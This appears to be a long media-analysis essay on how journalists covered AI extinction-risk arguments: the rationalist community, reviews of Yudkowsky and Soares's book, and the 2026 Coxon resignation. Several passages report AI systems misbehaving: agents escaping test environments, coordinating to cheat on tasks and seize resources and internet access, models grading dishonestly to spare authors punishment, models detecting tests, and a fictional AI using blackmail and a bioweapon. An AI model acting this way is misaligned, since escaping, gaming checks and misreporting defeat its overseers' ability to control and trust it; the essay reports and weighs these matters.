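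The complaint about the omission has some merit. An article about whether a community resembles a religion would be more complete with a sentence on its most notorious offshoot, the Zizians. That sentence would need careful wording, because an arrest or charge is not a conviction, and a charge against one person is not evidence against that person's friends, let alone everyone who reads LessWrong. The Zizians are relevant to a story about what the community has produced, but not to one about whether AI companies can control their systems.

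A week after Metz's article appeared, Brennan published an essay in Asterisk called "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" According to the summary in The Browser's *Rationalist Life*, Brennan asks why a community that formed around essays on thinking clearly has been host to groups with very strange beliefs, including claims of dealings with demons. In the earlier reply to Torres, Brennan had used the more familiar defence that every sufficiently large movement contains some people who do evil things. With the later essay's title, Brennan concedes that this defence isn't enough, because the community's size wouldn't explain an unusual number of such groups. Since an insider has raised the question, it is hard to call it a smear when a reporter asks it.

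Brennan also told Religion News Service that friends in the community talk and think in apocalyptic terms. Some work at Anthropic and care deeply about the world going well, while others think the company is making things worse. Brennan has often been to parties where about half the guests believed that the other half were "driving humanity extinct". The guests openly disagree about what to do, which a group that demanded obedience would not allow, though nearly all of them agree that extinction is a real possibility.

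### What a community's habits can prove

Information like this should change how much weight readers give to the community's testimony. Suppose 100 people each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. If their errors are independent, many cancel out and the average is quite reliable. If they have read the same essays and go to the same parties, they are likely to make the same errors. For *n* people whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the average is about as reliable as one from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of the 100 estimates is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

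If a reporter finds that a group of worried experts all came through the same forum, readers ought to know, and the reporter has a reason to look for people who reached the same view another way. Davis named one when he asked Metz how Hinton fit into the story, since Hinton had put the threat at more than 50% and clearly hadn't got the idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz answered that many of Hinton's students disagree with him. That is also worth reporting, but it is a disagreement between scientists, which makes it hard to describe only one side's view as faith. Surveys of AI researchers outside the community are even more useful.

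The correlation doesn't show the direction of the shared mistake. The 100 people may all be overestimating the danger, or they may be underestimating it because they share a hope that clever people can fix anything. The habits of a congregation, like a commercial motive, are therefore a reason to give testimony less weight, but they don't weaken the argument.

Even if a reporter showed that safety advocates have prophets, scriptures and an end of the world, readers would still need to ask whether a capable AI system could resist being switched off. When Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a single dense beginning, some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. That was a reason not to take his word for it, but it wasn't evidence that he was wrong, and astronomers settled the matter through observation.

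The cult description is also relevant because a belief that tends to make people violent or easy to exploit does harm even when it is true, and reporters should cover that harm. Andreessen's accusation after the attack on Altman's home is a claim of this kind. To support it, he would need to show that the warnings caused the violence, and a photo of Manson is not evidence of that.

### What Torres wants reporters to explain

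In the plea to journalists mentioned earlier, published on 2 November 2026, Torres writes that major outlets keep featuring Bostrom, Soares, Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo without telling readers what the four believe. Torres credits a handful of journalists, including Piper and Hashim, with knowing about the movement, and gives the rest seven questions that anyone covering the race to build superintelligence should be able to answer, ideally from memory. The media critic Jeff Jarvis had made much the same demand in September. Downes (2026), in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, called Jarvis's article "overstated and even crude" but "not wrong".

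Torres was active in the movement from 2009 to 2019 and was friends with Kokotajlo when Kokotajlo was a graduate student. Torres's account is therefore good evidence of what members believed in those years. It is less reliable on what someone like Coxon believes now, and reporters can ask him about that directly.

The first answer describes the worldview as a plan to build superintelligence, redesign humanity and fill the universe with trillions of digital people. Torres says that every major company in the race came out of the movement and began with this vision, and that profit became important only later. There is evidence for the connection. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and called him critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's early backers included people tied to effective altruism. Torres is right that reporters should explain this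 connection more often, because without it readers will struggle to understand why people who fear a technology are building it.

Torres's second answer is more slanted. It defines an existential risk as essentially any event that would prevent a "cosmic posthuman utopia", whereas Brennan defines it as human extinction or a greatly curtailed future, such as a permanent dictatorship. Longtermists do care about the utopia, and Torres is right that it shapes how some of them rank dangers. But someone who read only Torres's definition might conclude that people who don't want this utopia have nothing to lose.

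Companies warn that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Torres argues that a superintelligence with the goals its builders want would probably end the human species too, by replacing it with something else. Torres told Religion News Service that even in the best outcome of the AI race, our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". This view is easy to miss for anyone who knows the TESCREAL idea only as a way of mocking people who fear AI.

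Brennan disputes this as well. Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" Brennan has met, and Brennan would not call a person extinct if their memories and personality continued in a computer. Their disagreement is about what counts as survival, which philosophers have argued over for centuries. But a journalist who followed Torres's advice exactly would tell readers that the race to build superintelligence could end humanity, and would still have to explain why anyone thinks the builders could control the result.

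## Reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case for catastrophic AI risk to general readers in about 250 pages. More than twenty publications reviewed it before the end of the year. A reporter can profile the rationalists without explaining why they fear AI, but a reviewer of this book has a harder time avoiding the subject because the book is about little else. Readers can also check each review against the book.

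### What the book adds to the argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* differs from other warnings about AI mostly in its certainty. Many safety advocates say that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would do so, and that they don't mean this as hyperbole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a roundup of early reviews, reports that they put the chance of survival at roughly 0.5% to 2%. For a four-step argument to reach 98%, each step needs a probability of about 99.5%. A reviewer can therefore refute the title's claim by showing that one step has a 10% chance of failing, even though the risk would still be nearly 90%.

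Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the usual four steps. They point out that a company whose chatbot threatens a reporter can't find a faulty line of code and correct it. Systems that pursue goals do better on many tasks, so training favours them, but they think it "vanishingly unlikely" that the goals would suit humans. A superintelligence would pursue resources that people need to live, and it would be better at getting them. They don't claim to know how it would win, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program knows that he will lose but not which move will beat him.

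The middle of the book is a story in which a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which kills humanity with an engineered cancer. The last part demands a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI, enforced by military strikes if necessary. The halt might exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, had already put a shorter version online. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue goals and "very likely" to pursue the wrong ones, and that governments can still avert the catastrophe. Readers can use this summary to check how reviewers described the argument.

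### Ten reviews

Reviewers were kinder to the book than the complaint about journalists would suggest. David Shariatmadari wrote in The Guardian that the book was clear, though its conclusions were "hard to swallow", and he recommended its arguments to everyone with a stake in the future. Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times of London, found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong. McLauchlan restated the argument at some length in *Book of the Day*, a review in the New Zealand Listener. Lawson, who edits a journal for family doctors, admitted in a 2025 review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it "almost brings a blush" to repeat such a melodramatic message, but called the book grimly persuasive.

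The Spectator published opposing views of the book, so neither article alone shows what the magazine thinks of AI risk. Its American edition ran a favourable article in September. The article attributed the charge that the authors belong to a "geek-cult" to critics, and it let Soares explain his views. He told the magazine that someone born today was more likely to die because of AI than to finish high school. A month later, the British edition ran James Ball's *The end is nigh* (2025), one of the most scornful reviews of the book.

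Two reviewers had mixed views. Steven Levy wrote in Wired that his gut feeling was that the scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", but that he couldn't be sure. He found the proposed remedies even less plausible than the catastrophe. Gary Marcus, in the Times Literary Supplement, called the book "deeply flawed" but listed eight points on which he agreed with it, including that nobody knows how to make machines behave in ways compatible with human interests.

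Hostile reviewers disliked the book for different reasons. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual and said reading it was like being stuck in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. Grace Byron wrote in The Washington Post that it felt like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) wrote in the New Statesman that it was not a serious book. According to the subheading, Yudkowsky is confusing "a very human obsession with death" with fear of a "techno-deity". Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the book very readable but its argument "fatally flawed".

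Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic ran under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", which suggests the hype explanation. Religion News Service later likened his view to that of Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Becker may agree with them about the industry, but he says that Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike many loud forecasters, are "not grifters" and are "just wrong". *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, mainly criticizes the pair's logic, accusing them of relying on "unexamined premises" and of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence.

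All ten pieces in the table are reviews, so the distinction between news and opinion doesn't separate them. The other questions are whether the writer states the argument recognisably, gives a reason for accepting or rejecting one of its premises, or instead points to the motives or associations of the people making it. A single review can do all three, so the table classifies one passage from each.

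| Reviewer | Verdict | Passage | What the passage does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shariatmadari, The Guardian | Favourable | A superintelligence would be indifferent to people but would want the resources they need | States the argument recognisably |
| Levy, Wired | Mixed | "too bizarre to be true" | Reports a hunch |
| Marcus, Times Literary Supplement | Mixed | An AI might beat humanity in a conflict, but would not be certain to | Gives a reason against step 3 |
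| James Ball, The Spectator | Hostile | The book skips over "why safeguards would inevitably fail" | Gives a reason to doubt step 3 |
| Aron, New Scientist | Hostile | Disputes what it means for an AI to want something | Gives a reason against step 2 |
| Reason | Hostile | The definition of intelligence smuggles in the conclusion | Gives a reason against step 2 |
| Becker, The Atlantic | Hostile | No "evidence-based scientific case" | Says the evidence is missing |
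| Marche, The New York Times | Hostile | Compares the book to a Scientology manual | Uses association |
| Byron, The Washington Post | Hostile | "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored" | Attributes a motive |
| Watkins, New Statesman | Hostile | "a very human obsession with death" | Attributes a motive |

At least four of the seven hostile reviewers gave a reason for doubting the argument, if Becker's complaint about missing evidence counts. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it can't show how news reporters treat the subject, since newspapers commission reviews in order to print opinions. One reader chose and judged the passages, and another might have chosen different ones. Ball's review alone could have filled two rows. Before he gets to the argument, he raises two points that don't help readers judge whether safeguards would fail. He says that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter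 fan fiction inspired the leader of the Zizians and Caroline Ellison, who ran a trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's collapse.

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, which is not one of the ten reviews, attributes motives more clearly. It says that the book's content is "less interesting than what it leaves out", namely an "anti-human worldview", and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't really care whether the human species survives. The reviewer for Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, noticed the same omission and says that they play down their transhumanism. That reviewer strongly disagrees with transhumanism, but would not have written the review if dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares were advisable. Both reviewers told readers something true and relevant about the two authors, and Arc's reviewer also addressed their argument.

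### Complaints about particular reviews

Safety advocates complained most about Marche's review, which Mowshowitz called "highly unkind, also inaccurate". Marche had written that the book "fails to define the terms of its discussion". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, replied that it defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. The reviewer at Reason thought those definitions were bad, but Marche could not fairly say they were missing. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, joked that a Times reviewer apparently didn't need to read the book.

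Marche had less space than usual because he was also reviewing Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* in the same article, but more space seems unlikely to have prevented the error. The error was one reviewer's, and Mowshowitz found the newspaper's profile of Yudkowsky, by the reporter Kevin Roose, "fair, mostly accurate and in good faith".

Mowshowitz was less fair to Aron. He wrote that Aron never explains why the argument is flawed, "except to argue over the definition of 'wanting'", which he says the book answers in detail. But whether a trained system would want anything, in the sense of steering stubbornly towards some outcome, is close to the centre of the argument's second step. Aron therefore engaged with the argument, even if the book answers the objection. Mowshowitz could have made more of Aron's conclusion that the effort should go to "problems of science fact" such as climate change,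 which treats AI risk both as science fiction and as a distraction from real problems.

The dispute about definitions is real. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. If intelligence includes steering, then any superintelligence steers towards something by definition, and they seem to have assumed a premise without giving evidence for it. They can reply that companies are trying to build systems that steer, because customers pay for finished tasks. This is a better argument than the definition, and it makes the second step depend on how those systems behave.

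Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a second roundup, was friendliest to Marcus. It praised him for concentrating on what matters but corrected his summary, which had Yudkowsky and Soares saying that superintelligence "will inevitably come" and that it will "inevitably seek to eliminate all humans". The first misstates their view, since the book's title begins with "if" and its last part is a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The second makes the AI sound malicious, and Marcus went on to object that existing systems have shown no malice. That objection doesn't address their argument, because they expect AI to be indifferent to humans, as builders are to the ants when they put up a block of flats on an anthill.

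Marcus's stronger objection was that the story of Sable depends on a series of unlikely events (the AI makes a bioweapon, blackmails people, escapes notice), which makes the whole story improbable. Mowshowitz answered that the AI in the story keeps backup plans, so a single failure doesn't save anyone. If a plan needs five things to go right, each with a 50% chance, it succeeds about 3% of the time. With ten independent plans of that kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%, and with a hundred it is 96%. But the plans are independent only if the first failure doesn't put people on their guard. Marcus thinks it would, and that humans would then unite and fight back. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would turn off the data centres at the first sign of trouble. Their dispute is therefore about how governments and companies would react to a warning.

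The angriest exchange was over a review from inside the field, Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* in Asterisk. Collier wrote that the book was more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", and full of "premises that aren't fully explained". She said they had failed to change their minds as AI changed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI called it one of the lowest-quality reviews of the book. Mowshowitz disagreed with that ranking but found it the most disappointing, given where it appeared. Both he and Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, objected that Collier had treated the book's case as depending on "FOOM", the field's slang for an AI that improves itself from modest to overwhelming ability almost overnight. Sable, the AI in the book's story, does not improve itself this way.

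Collier partly conceded, writing under the reply that she had used "the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". She still maintained that the scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. In her view, gradual progress would give developers several meaningful tries at getting control right. Mowshowitz thinks even the present pace of progress is fast enough to leave only one real try, though with many warnings first.

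This dispute is about the fourth step, and smooth progress alone doesn't settle it. However gradually AI improves, some system will be the first that could win, and its makers will have practised only on systems that couldn't. Collier's argument depends on that practice carrying over from one system to the next. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, thought Collier had misdescribed the authors' views but still offered evidence for her position. Yudkowsky used to say that AI would pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. The transition has taken years, and Ladish thinks that systems in between might help people work out how to control stronger ones.

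In this exchange, the safety advocates found a misstatement and Collier corrected it, but a narrower disagreement remained. Bensinger's verdict does not mention that Collier was partly right.

### The reviewers' side

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, by Kelsey Piper, opens with the claim that when a book predicts everyone's death, "the only question that matters" is whether it is correct. That is an understandable view, but a reviewer also has to tell readers whether the book is worth buying and reading, because a bad book can have a true thesis. Shakeel Hashim wants journalists to take these dangers seriously, yet the line above his review in Transformer, *Book Review*, described the book as a potential "wakeup call" that was unfortunately "such a chore to read". Piper also wished the book had had a better editor.

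Much of the criticism concerned the parables that open every chapter. In one, gods compete to make their species dominate the earth, and the ape god's rivals can't see why thinking should matter. Another spends six pages on alien birds that care about the stones in their nests, to show that a mind might value odd things. James Ball compares the parables to a school play about road safety, and notes that sceptics in them tend to scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. Such stories can explain what the authors believe, but they give a doubter no reason to agree, because the authors decided who would die.

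The AI policy researcher David Manheim, who liked the style, wished critics would "engage more with the thesis" and complain less about the writing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge replied that Yudkowsky "makes it so much work to do so though. So many parables." James Miller, an academic who has written for newspapers, thought the complaints showed only that the authors had written for the public and not for LessWrong. John David Pressman, a programmer who accepts many of the book's individual statements, said that a real threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time". When Mowshowitz saw personal animosity in Pressman's review, Pressman defended the review as "basically fair" in the comments on *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

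Ball's substantive criticism is half right. He says that the book jumps from today's AI to one that kills everyone without explaining the route. Two chapters, "Learning to Want" and "You Don't Get What You Train For", explain part of that route, so "skips over" is too strong. But Ball also asks why safeguards would "inevitably" fail, and this is the book's weakest point. The claim that an AI's goals will almost certainly be fatal needs far more support than the claim that engineers can't choose those goals precisely. Ball also worries that enforcing the ban would start a nuclear war. A reviewer is entitled to judge that proposal separately, and a reader can accept the danger and still think the ban would be worse.

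Some safety researchers also found the book's certainty unconvincing. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, thought that its comparison with evolution was poor and that its argument had not changed enough in light of recent AI. He also suggested that an AI with somewhat wrong goals might be cautious enough to accept a salary instead of risking a takeover. Mowshowitz found this confused, since a much more capable AI would be giving up nearly everything for very little. Whether an AI would accept such a deal depends on how sure it is of winning, which brings the argument back to step three.

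In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critic argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that every condition for a good outcome will hold, which leaves at least a 10% chance that the race to superintelligence ends in ruin. MacAskill replies that the book doesn't argue for a "10% chance of ruin" and that he wasn't arguing against one. He is right that this claim differs from the book's, so safety advocates can't defend the book by citing a figure that would make its title false.

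Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who calls the risk real but "far lower" than the book says, objects in the comments on *A Review of Nina Panickssery's Review of Scott Alexander's* that MIRI's circle relies too much on analogies and simplified models of agents, and neglects evidence from modern machine learning. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on controlling AI, thought the first two parts were the best available explanation of the basic case for general readers, though he would tell them to skip the third. The thesis did not persuade him because the book leaves out counterarguments he considers crucial. Lawfare, which treats the case as resting on three unsettled questions, notes that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that survival was "unattainable" and has stayed about as pessimistic since, even though AI has changed a great deal. This may be because nothing since 2022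 bears on his reasons, or because he is ignoring the evidence.

Some supporters wanted the insiders to be quieter about such doubts. The writer Aella compared the situation to an astronomer who warns of an approaching asteroid and whose colleagues then publish essays saying that it is 20% slower than he thinks. In her comparison everyone agrees that the asteroid will hit, but MacAskill and Panickssery dispute its trajectory. *This is a review of the reviews* on LessWrong made a similar argument, and one commenter there wanted people who are "willing to act like soldiers from time to time". Another said that he had recommended the book to acquaintances and saved his nitpicking for LessWrong.

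This makes it harder to tell what safety advocates are asking of the press. If people who share most of the authors' fears should keep their objections private, a newspaper reviewer who prints the same objections will look like an enemy, however carefully she reads. Mowshowitz, by contrast, told critics to say what they believed and why, and he praised Marcus for doing it.

### The second step, a year later

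Several reviewers had objected that nothing shows an AI must come to want things. One, at the newsletter Changing Lanes, reposted the review in 2026 with a note that new evidence might count against this objection. According to Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished". The models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When they were told that good grades would lead to punishment instead, the share fell to 3%. The models seem to have been protecting the transcripts' authors, although their task was to grade accurately.

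This result is some evidence that models will pursue an outcome nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence for the book's conclusion, since sparing someone from punishment is a fairly humane goal. The reviewer deserves credit for publicising a result that weakened the review's main claim, which few people on either side of this dispute have done.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) assesses how the book has aged. It cites the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 and describes groups of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and obtain resources and internet access. Ball had asked why safeguards would fail, and in these cases some did. By the same account, however, each group of agents ended before the next one started. The agents had acted on goals their makers didn't intend, but they had not yet been able to stop anyone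 from correcting them.

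## Press coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. The posts drew a lot of publicity to the subject of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which had come out a year earlier. Coxon worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and one of his harsher critics, grants in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that he is "the real thing technically". Coxon won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked as a biostatistician before OpenAI hired him.

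Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He was most afraid of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030, and that they sounded more frightened in private than in the press. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

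Some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his figure of more than 10% in reply to Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reported that Hubinger admitted Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, concluded that Amodei and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts, only about whether a company that believes them should carry on.

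### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views by the next day, 169 million by 13 September and 173 million by 25 September. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen and can count the same person more than once, so the number of people who read it was well below 173 million.

Coxon's message was not new, but the earlier warnings below did not have the same effect on the public. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, compares Coxon's resignation with earlier ones. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million views. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking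 the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

Lichtenberg thinks the public had become more willing to listen because it had turned against data centres. Three organisations that track opinion dated that change to February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. This could explain why people were glad to hear somebody attack the AI companies, but people who worry about electricity prices don't necessarily expect AI to cause human extinction.

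Coxon gave Wired a more direct explanation, saying it was a question of timing because several AI systems had recently escaped from their test environments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A warning about uncontrollable AI is easier to believe a few weeks after two companies have lost control of their models. Both explanations are plausible, and one viral post is not enough evidence to tell how much each contributed.

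Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people who keep hearing a claim find it more plausible and so repeat it to others. Because a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, the enormous size of Coxon's audience is no reason to trust him more than Sharma.

Politicians responded quickly. Lichtenberg calls their response bipartisan, citing Bernie Sanders and the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who found the risk "scary as hell". That is true, but it suggests a more even split than there was. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, cites a count of 22 governors, senators and representatives who answered Coxon's post with calls to regulate AI, only three of whom were Republicans.

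### Interviews, jokes and a "psyop"

Fortune (2026) called Coxon's warning the first about AI to have truly gone mainstream. Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, then spoke to Time, Wired, Axios, Anderson Cooper on CNN and Bret Baier on Fox News. Other outlets simply reported the event. For example, PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) placed his fears alongside similar ones from inside and outside the industry.

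Some editors joked about Coxon in their headlines. Gizmodo titled its article *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, and the writer recommended hearing Coxon's best-known sentence from somebody holding a flashlight under their chin at a campfire. The Information used a milder label in *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. But the Gizmodo article was less dismissive than its headline. The writer also explained that Coxon expected the race between companies to produce AI that nobody could control, and mentioned that Hubinger had backed him up.

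The press did not ignore extinction risk in September 2026. Even Johnston, who defends the safety advocates, says that media outlets had run "weeks of serious coverage". Hashim's complaint that journalists scoffed at the subject may have been fair in late 2024, but it does not describe how they covered Coxon's resignation, the biggest AI story of 2026.

On X, Cooper's programme summarised the CNN interview by citing Coxon's fear of AI that makes itself more intelligent and his claim that companies are "compelled to race" towards a deadly technology, but it gave no reason why the technology would be deadly. Marcus complained that Coxon had not made his argument explicit, and The Daily Wire published much the same objection, that he never explained how AI gets from hacking one website to destroying humanity. Coxon could have explained this unprompted, but it was also an obvious question for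 an interviewer to ask.

Three days after the resignation, the podcast All-In released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" A psyop is a covert attempt to shape what people think. Kyle Paoletta describes the episode in *Autonomous agents* (Columbia Journalism Review, December 2026). The four hosts are venture capitalists who favour rapid, lightly regulated AI development. One of them, Chamath Palihapitiya, asked about "the game theory on the psyop", and another, Jason Calacanis, asked whether Coxon was "a rogue agent". David Sacks, an ally of Donald Trump, objected that Coxon had presented no new evidence and that it was "all just vibes".

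Sacks's objection was reasonable, but he also made a claim about motive when he said that "these groups" wanted a federal department of AI. People can want a new department because they are frightened. Safety advocates can fairly complain about the episode, but they can't blame newspaper reporters for it.

Paoletta argues that AI insiders have built their own media because they and journalists distrust each other. OpenAI bought the business show TBPN in spring 2026 for more than $100 million, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions to AI companies, produces its own podcast. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the TBPN host Jordi Hays said that wherever there is fear there is also "an opportunity for commercial solutions". The independent podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the way the AI agents coordinated to the army that Philip II of Macedon assembled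 for his son Alexander. Both hosts took the systems' abilities seriously, so "dismissal" isn't quite the right word for their response, though according to Paoletta, Patel was less interested in the alarm they caused.

### Four months or three years

Karl Bode is the angriest of the critics who call the coverage credulous. He says the whole news cycle rested on baseless comments by chief executives and the "vibes" of Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months". He accuses The New York Times of telling listeners that Coxon's "rebellion" would "change everything", although Coxon had provided "zero evidence" that software was about to kill them.

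The four months are correct. Coxon says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he stayed four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. But he had already done pretraining research at OpenAI for more than two years. Marcus therefore credits him with about three years at the two companies, and calls someone's description of him as an entry-level employee absurd. Bode doesn't mention OpenAI when he jokes about the lunch menu, so his readers could easily think Coxon had only four months' experience in the industry.

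Four months is a short time to judge how Anthropic makes decisions, and a reporter who quotes Coxon on that should say early how long he was there. According to The Daily Wire, the Journal did not mention this until the tenth paragraph. But Coxon's most important claim was about what people at both companies believe, and the three years matter more for that. Hubinger's reply matters even more, because he runs a team at Anthropic and confirmed the claim.

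Marcus thinks Coxon can testify to the state of mind inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but that some of what he says is speculation outside his expertise, and that the media "too rarely distinguishes" the two. Bode has a good case that Coxon offered little evidence for the risk of extinction, but "zero evidence" is hard to defend if it is also meant to cover what Coxon's colleagues believe.

In the posts that news outlets quoted, Coxon writes about hacking, power and resources, so Bode is also wrong to say that Coxon mainly fears software that has "gone sentient". Coxon came closest to mentioning sentience when he told Axios that models "know when they're being tested". A system can detect a test without being conscious, as a diesel car's software can detect an emissions test.

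The critics were right about the word "whistleblower". A whistleblower normally reveals hidden wrongdoing, and Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he feared the race would lead it to cut corners. Axios nevertheless called him a whistleblower in the interview's headline, when "resigned in protest" would have been accurate and almost as dramatic.

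Bode also complains that no journalist asked Coxon how he had voted. On Fox, Coxon had praised Trump as a dealmaker and agreed with him that global warming "doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Bode calls this climate change denialism, but someone can think the worst scenarios are exaggerated and still accept that the planet is warming. The remark may be a reason to doubt Coxon's judgement on subjects he hasn't studied, but it has no bearing on what his colleagues told him at work.

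Marcus also complains that a decade of warnings from safety advocates has made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever the advocates "scream that AI is going to kill us all". He doesn't try to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products, which improved greatly over the same decade. He also repeats the objection from his book review that nobody has shown convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human being, a point an interviewer could easily have raised with Coxon.

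The media critic Jeff Jarvis told Wall Street Journal reporters, more crudely, that the movement is a cult of eugenicists, which is roughly the TESCREAL theory without its qualifications. His remark might prompt a reporter to ask Coxon where his ideas came from, but it does not show that Coxon is a eugenicist.

### The complaint from Coxon's side

Coxon objected more to being labelled a doomer than to the questions. When Time asked him about the journalist Taylor Lorenz's remark that he was "doomer posting", he called the word "kind of insane", since anyone could read what the chief executives of AI companies had said in public. His answer shows that the fear isn't confined to a fringe, but not that the executives are right, and a critic who thinks they are selling something is unlikely to be persuaded by their statements.

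Some attacks on Coxon went beyond labeling him. Marcus mentions false claims about how long Coxon had been employed, which Marcus suspects came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) complains that several factions scapegoated Coxon based on personal details and his account's metadata. Lambert thinks Coxon acted sincerely and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views.

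Neither man accepts Coxon's forecast. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he does worry about cyberattacks on infrastructure and about biological risks. He doubts that recursive self-improvement will run away as Coxon fears, because people still have to decide how an organisation spends its resources, and because models that are superhuman at mathematics remain weak at other kinds of thinking. He expects "lossy" self-improvement, in which each gain is smaller than enthusiasts predict. Safety advocates say they want this kind of engagement. In the same article, he says that employees of the AI companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. His evidence for this is his friends' impressions, which are weaker support than he gives for his doubts about self-improvement.

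The Daily Wire's coverage focused almost entirely on the motive for the resignation. Its commentator calls Coxon a political operative and says there is no question that "This was an op". He suggests that Anthropic may have deployed Coxon because it was falling behind OpenAI and wanted regulations that would crush its rivals, but he offers no document or witness to support this. He also acknowledges that it would be strange for a company preparing to sell shares to the public to advertise the dangers of its own product. Yet he tells readers to take the concerns seriously whatever the motive for raising them, which few of the others who called the resignation a "psyop" did.

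### Who arranged the publicity

Some planning went into the announcement. The Journal published its exclusive shortly before 8 p.m. in New York, and Coxon posted within about 20 minutes. Parker Thayer, a researcher who opposes the safety advocates, noticed that officers of three groups campaigning on AI had shared the first post within 15 minutes. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Thayer saw this as the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". Elon Musk replied that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been laid long before. Within days Musk, who owns an AI company, had joined Altman and Amodei in calling for slower development.

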